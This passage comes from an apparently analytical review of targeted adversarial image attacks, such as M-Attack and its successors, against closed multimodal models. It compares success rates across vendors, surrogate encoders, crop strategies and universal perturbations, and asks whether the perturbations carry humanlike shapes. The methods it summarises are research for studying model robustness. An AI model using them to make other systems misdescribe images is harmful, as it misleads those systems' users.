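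The third reading, that the attack's constraints produce the picture-like look, concerns only the perturbations, so it predicts nothing about particular victim models. On this reading, the perturbations sent to GPT-6 Astra should look as much like pictures as those sent to GPT-5, because M-Attack's constraints and surrogates have stayed the same. But they succeed less than half as often against GPT-6 Astra, so looking like a picture is not enough to make a perturbation transfer.

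A low success rate also doesn't show that a closed model shares few features with open encoders. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack, VISTA, covers parts of the source image, has an open model describe what remains, and concentrates the perturbation where covering the image changed the descriptions most. It also uses eight surrogates from several families, whereas M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders. Without querying Claude beforehand, VISTA succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64% of attempts, compared with 9% for M-Attack at the same budget. Claude must therefore share usable features with open encoders that M-Attack's perturbations mostly lacked or contained too weakly.

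Success rates against OpenAI's models have also risen again with newer attacks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, match the altered image first to a coarse version of the target and then to finer ones. Wizwand lists their attack at 60.8% on GPT-5.4. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reached 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 25.0% for the better of two strong rivals, one of which was M-Attack-V2. It averaged 66.7% across five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs tested on each. Any changes OpenAI made after GPT-5 did not remove the weakness that these attacks exploit.

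### How much of the target gets through

A description can count as a success under ASR by naming only the general subject, so the keyword rates better measure how much detail the model picks up. M-Attack-V2 has an ASR of 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but a KMR-c of 48%, so about half of the descriptions contain every keyword of the target. On GPT-6 Astra, the rates are 60% and 20%. A successful attack therefore usually produces a description with the right subject and some of its details.

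KMR-a needs more care because even failed attacks score above zero. AttackVLM has an ASR of 0% to 2% on GPT-6 Astra but a KMR-a of 13% to 14%, and its rates are similar on the other current models. These matches are probably coincidental, because keywords are everyday words for the subject, action or setting, and an accurate description of the source image will sometimes contain one. For example, a description of a source photo taken on a lawn could match the target keyword "grass".

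One can correct for this roughly. Suppose 14% of descriptions would match a keyword whether or not the attack worked. M-Attack-V2's KMR-a of 69% on GPT-6 Astra then implies that the attack itself accounts for matches in

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.14}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.64$$

or 64% of images. For M-Attack, a KMR-a of 51% becomes 43%. These figures are close to the success rates of 60% and 40%, which is reassuring, because the two measures rely on different information. The judge compares two descriptions by the same model, while KMR uses keywords that people chose.

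KMR-c has no such floor. AttackVLM scores 0% on nearly every current model, so a description that contains all of a target's keywords is unlikely to be a coincidence. The maximum rate is probably below 100%, however, because even an accurate description of the unaltered target would sometimes leave out a keyword. KMR-c is also stricter for some targets than others, since they have between one and four keywords. For a target with only one, KMR-a and KMR-c are the same test.

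The detailed matches show that the perturbation encodes more than a general category. If a model describes a child eating cake when the source photo shows something unrelated, the perturbation must contain information about the subject, the action and the food. That information could be in visible shapes or in patterns that people don't use to recognize what's in an image.

### Smaller budgets

The success rates depend heavily on the budget. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 at three settings on 100 pairs, with these results:

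| Closed model | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

In 2025, M-Attack showed a similar rise in success rate on GPT-4o, from 26% at a budget of 4 to 82% at 8 and 95% at 16. On some models, the success rate rises quite suddenly. Every attack that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at most 5% of the time at a budget of 8. At 16, a version of VISTA that queries Claude itself while preparing the attack reached 70%.

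Attacks succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget, but this doesn't favour any of the interpretations. Higher contrast makes a faint wheel easier to detect, and it has the same effect on a fine texture that only models use.

At a budget of 4, no pixel value changes by more than 1.6% of the range, and the average change is about 3.3 steps out of 255. Grok still gives a target-like description for 57 of the 100 images, and 15 descriptions contain every keyword. If humanlike shapes cause this, Grok must respond to them at extremely low contrast and let them outweigh a source object that is still there at full contrast. A model that used shapes roughly as people do probably would not give them that much weight. This doesn't rule out humanlike features, but a model can recognize a wheel by the same shape as people do and still respond to that shape much more strongly.

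### Vague answers

A failed attack can still change how the model describes the source image. Li, Zhao and colleagues examined the answers to failed attacks by AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, and found many with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". They estimated that around 20% of the answers were vague in this way, but the share ranged from 6% for AttackVLM on GPT-4o to 76% for AnyAttack on Gemini 2.0. They conclude that the models detect something unusual in the image but can't interpret it, because the perturbation lacks clear detail.

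A simpler explanation for the vague answers is that large perturbations make a picture look worse. The average change is about 9 steps for AttackVLM, 12 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA. The share of vague answers rises in the same order, from 6% to 13% to 21% on GPT-4o and from 11% to 13% to 29% on Claude 3.5. Three attacks are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini 2.0 gave about as many vague answers for AnyAttack as for SSA-CWA. But one would expect this pattern if the models were simply describing a grainy image.

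Random noise of the same strength would be a good control. If it produced just as many vague answers, the vague answers to the adversarial images would not be evidence that the models had partly recognised the target. Vague answers that describe something resembling the target, such as "a blurry metal tube" for a cannon, would be even better evidence of partial recognition.

### Models that reason about the image

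Reasoning before answering mostly doesn't help models resist these attacks. M-Attack had a 94% success rate on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, about the same as on GPT-4o. Its success rate was 37% on Claude 3.7 and 35% on the version that reasons before answering. On GPT-5, the rate fell from 98% at low reasoning effort to 93% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error for 100 pairs.

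Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens because the reasoning takes place in text while the encoder stays the same. If the encoder's output already represents a cannon, the model can't recover the turtle by reasoning about that output for longer.

OpenAI's o3 is a harder test of this explanation because it can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of the pairs. o3 sometimes detected suspicious artefacts. In one type of response, it marked the central area as uncertain and zoomed in to inspect it, but its final answer was close to the target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a 67% success rate for the original M-Attack on o3, so the model isn't equally vulnerable to every attack.

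Zooming in may be a poor defence against these attacks in particular, because an enlarged section of the image is much like the random crops on which the attacker computed the perturbation. When o3 zooms in on a suspicious region, it may therefore get another image that resembles the target. An attack computed only on whole images would test this explanation, provided that it transferred to o3.

In these cases, o3 detected that the pictures had been altered but did not identify the originals. These two abilities were also distinct in the human viewers described earlier.

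### What a closed model's answer can establish

The published rates imply that many of the same images mislead models from different vendors. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97 of 100 pairs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98 with Grok 4.7 and 95 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every model received the same altered images, at most 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 images failed on any of these three models, so at least 90 misled all three. The attack failed on 40 pairs with GPT-6 Astra, so at least 50 images misled the models from all four companies.

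The four models are unlikely to have arrived at the same wrong subject for unrelated reasons. The overlap is good evidence for shared features in a broad sense, and evidence against the idea that the perturbations work only through quirks of CLIP.

Transfer is much weaker evidence that the features the models share are humanlike. All four companies probably trained their encoders on large collections of images from the internet, as the makers of CLIP did, so the encoders could also share non-robust features. One or more of the closed encoders could even be derived from an open one, in which case transfer would show little more than that a model resembles the one it came from.

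A successful attack also doesn't show how much the model uses those features in ordinary photos. A failed attack is even harder to interpret. The closed model may lack the features or respond to them too weakly, or the vendor's software may have removed them by altering the image before the model received it.

Testing the same attacks on newer closed models won't settle these questions, because each new model may differ from the last in several undisclosed ways at once. Researchers can, however, keep the closed model fixed and change only the surrogates, the crops or the target to find out which of these the transfer depends on.

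## Experiments that change one part of the attack

Random cropping was the main new idea in M-Attack. To test its effect, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* compares four versions of the attack, which crop both images, only the source, only the target, or neither. Cropping neither, which is the whole-image matching described earlier, transferred worst. Cropping only the target also failed on most images, while cropping only the source worked about as well as cropping both. For Claude 3.5, Li, Zhao and colleagues favour cropping both in the main text but cropping only the source in the appendix, so the difference is probably too small to measure with 100 pairs.

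Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from cropping the source. This is surprising if M-Attack works by adding more detail from the target, as Li, Zhao and colleagues believe. Cropping the target is the obvious way to add such detail to the perturbation, because each crop enlarges part of the target, such as a cannon's wheel. Cropping the source adds no information about the target and only filters out patterns that work in a single position.

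Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced cropping with other random changes to the source image. Rotating or shifting it worked reasonably well, but colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours, led to much lower success rates. They argue that the attack benefits from working on part of the image at a time, since rotation and shifting, like cropping, push some of the image out of the frame and colour jitter doesn't. But rotation and shifting also move the rest of the image, which could explain the difference instead. Shifting the image and wrapping whatever leaves one side around to the other could separate the two explanations, because it moves the image without losing any of it.

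The attack still transferred poorly with colour jitter, which is mild evidence against the idea that any constraint favouring humanlike patterns will improve transfer. People recognise a cannon in a bluish photo as well as in an off-centre one, so requiring a perturbation to work under colour changes should also make it more humanlike. The main problem with whole-image matching seems to be that the perturbation depends on position, although the colour changes may also have been too mild to filter out much.

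M-Attack-V2 averages over ten source crops at each step to filter out more of this dependence. Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 68% on GPT-6 Astra and 58% on GPT-6 Luna with the full method. Using a single crop per step lowered the rates to 57% and 44%, and also removing the auxiliary target images lowered them to 49% and 32%. Only the drop from making both changes is clearly larger than the spread between repeated runs.

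The size of the crops also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried four ranges, with these success rates:

| Share of the image in each crop | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10% to 90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% to 90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50% to 100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Small crops probably work badly because the closed model receives the whole image. The attack enlarges a crop with 10% to 40% of the image's area by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 before passing it to the surrogates, so a wheel is much larger in their input than in the closed model's. Perturbations seem to work best at roughly the scale at which the attacker computed them.

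Cropping therefore improves transfer, and it may well also make perturbations look more like pictures. If it does both, the attacks with the most picture-like perturbations would tend to be the most successful even if the closed models ignored the visible shapes. This complicates a common argument for humanlike features, which relies on that correlation.

### Removing surrogates from the ensemble

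When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced M-Attack's ensemble with a single surrogate, its success and keyword matching rates fell by about 40%. They also found that cropping and the ensemble together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this if cropping mainly removes patterns that depend on position, and the ensemble mainly removes patterns that only one encoder responds to. A pattern with either weakness fails to transfer, so removing just one weakness helps little.

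They then removed each of the three CLIP encoders, which have different patch sizes, in turn:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the 32-pixel encoder | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without the 16-pixel encoder | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the 14-pixel encoder | 66% | 39% | 17% |

The 14-pixel encoder mattered most on GPT-4o and Gemini, and the 32-pixel encoder made hardly any difference on them, but the attack almost always failed on Claude without the 32-pixel encoder. In a separate test with pairs of surrogates, replacing a CLIP encoder with the one from BLIP-2, an open captioning model, raised the success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini but lowered the rate on Claude from 17% to 4%.

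Li, Zhao and colleagues explain this by what the perturbations look like. In their magnified examples, encoders with small patches produce finer details, while the 32-pixel encoder better preserves the overall structure. They suggest that Claude responds to consistent overall structure, and GPT-4o and Gemini to detail. This is a version of the humanlike explanation, in which the models differ only in whether they rely on an object's outline or its details.

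But the three surrogates differ in more than patch size. The 14-pixel encoder is also much larger than the others, and it was trained on different data than some other CLIP models. A better test would change little besides the patch size.

### Patch size and training without captions

Zhao and colleagues came close to such a test while choosing the surrogates for M-Attack-V2. They computed perturbations on four pairs of encoders and tried them on GPT-4o and on newer versions of Gemini and Claude:

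| Surrogates | Patch size | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 pixels | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 pixels | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 pixels | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 pixels | 91% | 81% | 5% |

The cleanest comparison is between the CLIP pairs with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches, because all four encoders have the same network size and each pair contains one original CLIP model and one trained on the open LAION collection. A 224-by-224-pixel image divides into 49 patches at 32 pixels and 196 at 16 pixels. Switching from the 32-pixel pair to the 16-pixel pair raised the success rate by 17 points on GPT-4o and 32 points on Gemini, but lowered it by 54 points on Claude 3.7.

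A purely humanlike explanation does not easily account for this. Encoders with either patch size can recognise a cannon, presumably partly by its barrel and wheels. If the perturbations worked because they contained a faint barrel and wheels, the attacker's choice between these encoders shouldn't matter so much. The 16-pixel perturbations evidently contained enough of the target for GPT-4o to describe it in 96 of 100 cases, but Claude 3.7 did so in only 16.

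Zhao and colleagues also measured how well perturbations from each open encoder transferred to the others, using 1,000 images and a score where higher means better transfer. Some encoders may produce high scores for any pair of images, so it is safest to compare scores on the same receiving encoder. On the original CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, perturbations from the other encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 0.58. Those from the eight encoders with smaller patches scored between 0.30 and 0.39, whether they came from CLIP, BLIP-2 or DINOv2.

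Perturbations transfer much more easily from an encoder with coarse patches to one with finer patches than the other way round. On the original 16-pixel CLIP model, perturbations from the two 32-pixel encoders scored 0.53 and 0.55, almost as high as the 0.57 from the other 16-pixel encoder. Claude 3.7 behaved like a 32-pixel encoder in this respect, while GPT-4o and Gemini behaved like encoders with finer patches. Claude's difference might come from its encoder or from how Anthropic's software resized the image before encoding.

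Random cropping changes how much of the original image fits into one patch, because each crop is enlarged, but M-Attack's crops enlarge the image by a factor of at most 1.4. If M-Attack-V2 uses the same range, a 32-pixel patch covers between 23 and 32 pixels of the original image, and a 16-pixel patch covers between 11 and 16. These ranges don't overlap, so the surrogate pairs with these patch sizes could favour patterns at different scales despite the cropping. A 14-pixel patch covers between 10 and 14 pixels, which overlaps heavily with the range for 16-pixel patches. This fits the similar results for the 14-pixel and 16-pixel pairs.

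The patterns could therefore still be humanlike shapes, with Claude 3.7 picking up only the coarse ones. Doubling the size of an image altered using the 16-pixel encoders would test this, because its 16-pixel patterns would become 32-pixel ones. If Claude then described the target, scale would be the explanation. But people can recognise a cannon at either size, so a model that stops recognising it when the pattern shrinks by half is using the shape differently from people, if it is using the shape at all. Non-robust features would explain this dependence on scale more naturally, because a fine texture exists only at one scale and encoders with similar patches would be more likely to learn it.

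The results for DINOv2 fit the humanlike explanation better. DINOv2 is a family of encoders that, unlike CLIP, learned from images alone. Perturbations made with two DINOv2 encoders misled GPT-4o 91% of the time, whereas DINOv2 would be a poor surrogate if the perturbations exploited some peculiarity of matching images with captions. When two very different ways of learning lead to the same usable feature, that feature is more likely to be a real characteristic of cannons and less likely to be an accident of training.

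That pattern could still be non-robust. A fine grain typical of cannon photos would be just as useful to an encoder trained without captions. The DINOv2 perturbations also seem to contain somewhat less detail. On GPT-4o, 15% of the descriptions included every keyword of the target, compared with 24% for the 14-pixel CLIP pair. DINOv2's success rates vary across the three closed models in almost exactly the same way as those of the CLIP pair with the same patch size, so patch size predicts the results here better than the use of captions does.

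Training matters more for transfer between some of the open encoders. On the medium-sized DINOv2 encoder, perturbations from the other two DINOv2 encoders scored 0.45 and 0.32, while those from CLIP and BLIP-2 scored between 0.11 and 0.24. Patch size can't explain the gap, because all of the DINOv2 encoders and several of the low-scoring CLIP models have 14-pixel patches.

An attacker can combine encoders with different patch sizes. Zhao and colleagues tested six ensembles of four encoders, each combining the two CLIP models that use 32-pixel patches with two encoders that use finer ones. Every ensemble had a success rate of at least 97% on GPT-4o, 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59% on Claude 3.7. A single perturbation can evidently contain patterns at several scales, so an image that misleads all three closed models may mislead each one through a different pattern. Success on many models is therefore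 weaker evidence that they all share one feature.

Zhao and colleagues haven't reported the same comparison of pairs for the current closed models, but they did test adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family: a DINOv2 encoder and InternVL3, a small open model that answers questions about images. The success rate rose by 13 points on GPT-6 Astra, 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 on GPT-6 Luna. On the models from Anthropic, xAI and Google, the rate was already at least 95% and rose by one to four points.

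The extra surrogates improved results on all the OpenAI models, but the gains may be smaller than they seem. In another run, M-Attack-V2 reached 69% on GPT-6 Astra without the extra surrogates, only four points below the result with them. Zhao and colleagues also added both surrogates at once, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from DINOv2's training without captions or from InternVL3.

The surrogates limit which features an attacker can find, but the attack method matters at least as much as the choice of surrogates. MPCAttack, whose perturbations the introduction mentioned as capturing the target's characteristics, uses three CLIP encoders and the same two additional models. When M-Attack-V2 used these five surrogates, it outperformed MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models.

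### Other kinds of source images

All of these tests start from ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues also used chest X-rays and aerial photographs as source images, with the same targets, budget and settings. They argue that if M-Attack-V2 exploited regularities of ordinary photos, its advantage should shrink sharply on these images.

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of the X-rays against GPT-4o, 95% against Gemini 2.5 and 83% against Claude 3.7. On the aerial photos, its success rates against the same three models were 93%, 97% and 73%. On ordinary photos, with the same surrogates, they were 99%, 97% and 67%.

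But the argument is incomplete, because the target images were still ordinary photos. If encoders recognise cannon photos by a particular grain, the attack can add that grain to an X-ray as easily as to a picture of a turtle. The test does show that the source image needn't resemble the target, or even be a typical internet photo. Testing whether the attack depends on the regularities of ordinary photos would require changing the target, for example to a line drawing of a cannon, which has a cannon's shape without the grain of a photo.

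M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 give conflicting evidence on whether X-rays are also easier sources because a faint shape stands out against their large smooth areas. M-Attack-V2 had its highest success rate on Claude 3.7 with X-rays, but the original M-Attack did worse on X-rays (31%) than on aerial photos (48%).

### One perturbation for many images

If a perturbation is a faint picture of its target, it should have a similar effect on any photo, whatever the photo shows. An attacker should then be able to compute it for one photo and add it to others.

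In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations also work on photos other than those they were made for. They used 100 target images and the usual budget of 16. For each target, they computed perturbations from 20 source photos and kept 30 others for testing. M-Attack's perturbations succeeded on GPT-4o 91% of the time with the original photos and 3% of the time with new ones. The success rate of FOA-Attack, whose perturbations Jia and colleagues describe as closer in meaning to the target, fell from 93% to 3%.

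When an attacker adds an M-Attack perturbation to a different photo, the closed model stops describing the target, even though any shapes visible in the magnified perturbation are still there, with the same contrast and in the same place. The visible shapes therefore can't be sufficient on their own, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the humanlike explanation.

The perturbation may still complete a shape that is partly present in the source image, much as a few pencil strokes can turn a stain into a face. Lu and colleagues describe an example where FOA-Attack used shadows in the source photo to make a closed model report a cat. The altered image could then contain a cat that people would recognize, even though neither the source nor the perturbation contains one alone. Checking this requires looking at the altered image as well as the magnified perturbation.

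Lu and colleagues also developed TarVRoM-Attack, which computes a single perturbation for many photos at once. At each step, it adds the current perturbation to the source photos, then adjusts the perturbation to bring the photos' embeddings closer to the target's. To make the goal more stable, it compares each altered photo with several crops of the target, including one centred on the region with the highest attention. It also gives more weight to the parts of each source photo that already resemble part of the target.

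The resulting patterns succeeded on 62% of new photos with GPT-4o, 57% with Gemini 2.0 and 16% with Claude. The number of source photos used to compute the pattern makes a large difference, as these success rates on GPT-4o show:

| Source photos used | Success on those photos | Success on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 98% | 27% |
| 10 | 87% | 42% |
| 20 | 86% | 62% |

A perturbation optimised on two source photos can still depend on details of those photos. When there are 20, a pattern that needs a particular shadow or edge is useless for most of them, so a larger share of the perturbation has to work regardless of what is in the photo. Success on new photos was still rising at 20 source photos, so using more might raise it further.

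In this respect, a universal perturbation acts like a faint picture, because it makes GPT-4o report the target against most backgrounds. Lu and colleagues also find, from looking at examples, that their patterns are more structured than those of other attacks. The constraint-based reading predicts this, because having to work on many photos constrains the pattern. The comparison is loose, however, because their attack differs from the others in several ways.

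Other results fit the analogy less well. A reflection of the target would contain all of its details, but only 10% of GPT-4o's descriptions of new photos matched all three of the target's keywords, and 35% matched at least two. The patterns convey the general subject more reliably than the particular scene. A texture spread over the whole image would also work against any background, so a pattern's success on different source images doesn't establish that the model responds to a shape. A useful control would add an ordinary low-contrast copy of the target photo at the same perturbation budget. If the copy failed where the optimised pattern succeeded, the pattern would have to contain something more effective than a faint picture.

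Part of the perturbation may not depend on the target. Lu and colleagues first computed a common starting pattern from many different targets and then adapted it to each one. After 50 rounds of adaptation, the patterns succeeded on 55% of new photos with GPT-4o, compared with 25% for patterns that started from zero. After 300 rounds, the rates were 62% and 52%. A starting pattern that is equally useful for a cat and a cannon can't be a faint picture of either. It might weaken the encoder's response to the source photo's content, which would make it easier for a faint picture of the target to dominate. It could also just be a good starting point for the optimisation.

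### Models that rely on different parts of an image

The surrogate comparisons suggest that encoders have usable features in common, but they don't show whether those features come from the same parts of a picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared maps of the image regions most important to different models. For each pair of models, they took the most important 20% of patches in each map and divided the area the two sets share by the area they cover together, which gives 1 for identical sets.

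For SigLIP, an open encoder that also learned from images and text, and CLIP's 14-pixel encoder, it was 0.16. For LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, and the same CLIP encoder, it was 0.11. To put these numbers in perspective, two sets of patches chosen at random would share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the image and together cover 36%, which gives

$$\frac{0.04}{0.20 + 0.20 - 0.04} \approx 0.11$$

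LLaVA's map therefore overlaps with CLIP's no more than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly partly because models rely on different visual evidence.

However, LLaVA uses this type of CLIP encoder itself, so all its information about an image comes from the encoder's features. In the same study, perturbations computed on that encoder also transferred to LLaVA better than those from any other surrogate. The two models clearly share features even though their maps hardly agree, so such maps are a poor guide to whether models share features. This is perhaps because LLaVA's language part uses different patches than the encoder does when it summarizes the image.

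The maps agree somewhat better when they account for the image's caption. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the regions that best matched a short description of the image, such as the dog in a picture of a dog on grass. The overlap with LLaVA's map doubled to 0.22. Covering these regions removed more keywords from the model's captions than covering the same number of random patches. This fits the view that models rely on the objects people would name, though not necessarily on the same patterns in them.

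Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that concentrates the changes on these regions. This raised the success rate on three open models by about six to eight points compared with spreading the same total budget evenly. Part of the gain may come from stronger local changes, since their method fixes only the average budget and lets pixels on the object exceed it.

Their success rates are generally lower than those of M-Attack. With a perturbation budget of 8 and CLIP's encoder with 14-pixel patches as the only surrogate, the new attack misled LLaVA 55% of the time. The rate was 37% with a 16-pixel CLIP encoder, 34% with SigLIP and 20% with a DINOv2 encoder. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the success rate stayed at or below 20% even at a budget of 16. This looks inconsistent with the 91% success rate on GPT-4o of an attack that used two DINOv2 encoders.

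The attacks have different goals, though. Zhang and colleagues' attack is untargeted, which should be easier than making the model name a particular target. But there are many ways to move an embedding away from its original position, and most of them may be specific to one encoder. With a real target photo, the optimisation moves the embedding towards content that other encoders also represent.

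The number of surrogates and the use of random changes to the image seem to matter more than the attack's goal. When Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders and randomly transformed the image during optimisation, their attack misled GPT-4o 80% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 67% and GPT-5.4 82%. Simpler attacks also improved greatly under these conditions. One that ignores the caption and only pushes the image's embedding away from the original reached 46% on GPT-4o and 53% on GPT-5.4. The models presumably relied on the same parts of each picture as before, so differences in which parts they rely on can't have been the main obstacle to transfer.

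## What the perturbations show and whether the visible part does the work

Claims about what these perturbations contain rest largely on magnified pictures that the attackers themselves chose and prepared. Li, Zhao and colleagues print perturbations from M-Attack next to some from older attacks in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They find almost nothing related to the target in AttackVLM's perturbations. SSA-CWA and AnyAttack produce rough shapes, and AnyAttack's look like a template laid over the photo. M-Attack's perturbations contain finer details of the target.

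M-Attack also transfers best, which seems to support the view that visible detail causes transfer, but how the perturbations look matches how well they transfer only loosely. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the shapes from SSA-CWA and AnyAttack in much the same way, yet on GPT-4o AnyAttack succeeded 42% of the time and SSA-CWA only 9%.

### Pitfalls of looking at magnified perturbations

Li, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 5 and raised their sharpness and colour saturation by a factor of 1.5. Sharpening strengthens edges and saturation strengthens colour differences, so both can turn a weak outline into one that people recognise. The closed model, however, receives the perturbation without any of these changes.

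The display can also add shapes that the attack didn't produce. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a lemon photo. An attacker who keeps the altered image within the valid range can only darken a pixel that is already at maximum brightness. The bright parts of the lemon therefore leave an imprint on the perturbation, whatever change the attacker wanted there. This imprint resembles the source image, so it can't explain a visible cannon in an altered turtle photo, but it can make a perturbation look more structured.

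A bigger problem is that readers usually know what they are supposed to see. Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that some adversarial images "make sense" once the viewer knows the machine's label. They showed people abstract patterns that an image classifier had labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to guess which of two labels the classifier had chosen. People guessed correctly 74% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

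Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement depends heavily on which other labels people can choose. They showed people ten of the same images and offered four labels for each, including the classifier's. When the other three were random, people agreed with the classifier on 49.8% of the images. When the other three also fit the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, one image contained a bright orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, and the other labels were lighter, missile and table lamp. People could tell that the curve might be a volcano, but they couldn't tell whether it was a volcano or a lamp.

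Agreement also depended on which images were chosen. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared images that had looked most like their category in a preliminary test with those that had looked least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the same method had generated both.

Both problems apply to the published perturbations. A reader who knows the target is a cannon may see a barrel in a long smudge that could just as well be a telescope. And a few examples selected by the researchers don't show how often perturbations in general contain anything recognisable.

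Zhao and colleagues come closer to a systematic comparison by showing successes and failures of M-Attack-V2 side by side. They report that the successful perturbations contain clearer shapes related to the target, as one would expect if the shapes helped the attack succeed. But they also report that successful attacks tend to have neater targets, with the object closer to the centre. A photo of a single cannon on a plain background probably gives the encoders a clearer signal than a crowded battlefield. That could make the perturbation more readable and the attack more successful even if the readable shapes had no effect on the closed model.

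There were also very few failures to compare. The examples come from GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. M-Attack-V2 failed on at most 4 of 100 pairs in each reported test on GPT-5, so only a few pairs can have failed on all three models, unless the examples come from a different test.

Pixel statistics can't replace visual inspection, as the earlier comparison of failed perturbations with a uniform distribution illustrated. An experiment by Menn and colleagues with attacks on image classifiers also illustrates this. They reduced each perturbation to two values, so that every pixel value rose or fell by the same amount, about 5 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and made random noise from the same two values. Four classifiers labelled 82% of the images correctly both with and without the noise, but only 13% with the perturbations. The changes were the same size, so the arrangement of increases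 and decreases must have made the difference. A measure of meaning would have to capture that arrangement and whether people recognise anything in it.

### A picture in the average of 2,700 perturbations

Menn and colleagues measured whether people could recognise anything in perturbations. They suspected that ordinary perturbations contain recognisable shapes, but that these are hard to see because each network adds its own noise and captures only some of the object's features. If so, averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the partial shapes.

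They took 200 photos from 20 categories, including cannons, tree frogs and teapots. For each photo, they computed untargeted attacks on each of 270 image classifiers, using ten copies of the photo with slightly different random noise, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations into one. They asked people to assign each averaged perturbation to one of the 20 categories. People chose the original photo's category 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

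However, the attack was untargeted, so the people in this test were recognising the source object, not a target. These perturbations lower the contrast of the features that identify the source object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. The average perturbation for a tree frog is roughly a photographic negative of the frog, and they inverted it before showing it to people.

A readable negative of a frog does not establish that classifiers recognise the frog by the same shapes as people do. Subtracting a faint copy of the whole photo would also produce a readable negative, and it would weaken the frog's fine textures along with its outline. People would recognise the outline in the negative even if the classifiers had been relying on the textures.

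Averaging can also create a picture that none of the individual perturbations contained. Menn and colleagues repeated the procedure for ten photos with an attack that changes only three pixels at a time. The averages again resembled the original objects, although three pixels are too few to depict any of them. The average in this case shows where small changes affect the classifiers most. Perturbations that cover the whole image could still contain faint shapes individually, but the average can't prove that they do.

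Menn and colleagues used another classifier, VGG-16, instead of people to judge perturbations computed on a single network. VGG-16 identified the original category from 56% of the averaged perturbations for their main attack, but from only 5.5% of those computed on one network, which is about chance. People did much better than VGG-16 on the averages, so they might also have recognised some of the single-network perturbations.

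These apparently unreadable perturbations still transferred to some extent, lowering accuracy from about 81% to 63% on three classifiers that were not used to compute them. Random noise had no such effect. The averaged perturbations lowered accuracy to 13%. Averaging therefore improves both readability and transfer, as cropping may, but it could improve each for a different reason. It keeps whatever the 270 networks have in common, which may include non-robust features as well as the frog's outline.

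The averages are still some evidence for humanlike features. If classifiers had shared only patterns unrelated to the visible form of objects, people should not have been able to sort the averages into the right categories. The added noise didn't produce the shapes, because similar but less distinct ones appeared without it.

#### Changing only the object or only the background

Menn and colleagues also came close to testing whether the visible part of a perturbation causes its effect. They used outlines drawn around the objects in the photos to split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background, then applied each part separately at equal strength.

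The classifiers labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photos correctly. Changing only the object lowered this to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while changing only the background lowered it to between 61% and 69%. The object changes had the larger effect even though the objects covered only about 45% of the area. In the version without added noise, making the background changes five times as strong barely lowered accuracy further, while stronger changes to the object lowered it to as little as 11%.

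Menn and colleagues conclude that features people can identify are critical to fooling the networks. But they compared regions of the image, not visible and invisible patterns. The area inside a frog's outline contains its skin texture as well as its eyes and legs, so a network that used only the texture would also be most vulnerable there. Attacking only the background still lowered the networks' accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points, which is slight evidence against the conclusion. People also use backgrounds to recognise objects, but this drop can't come from the shape of the object itself.

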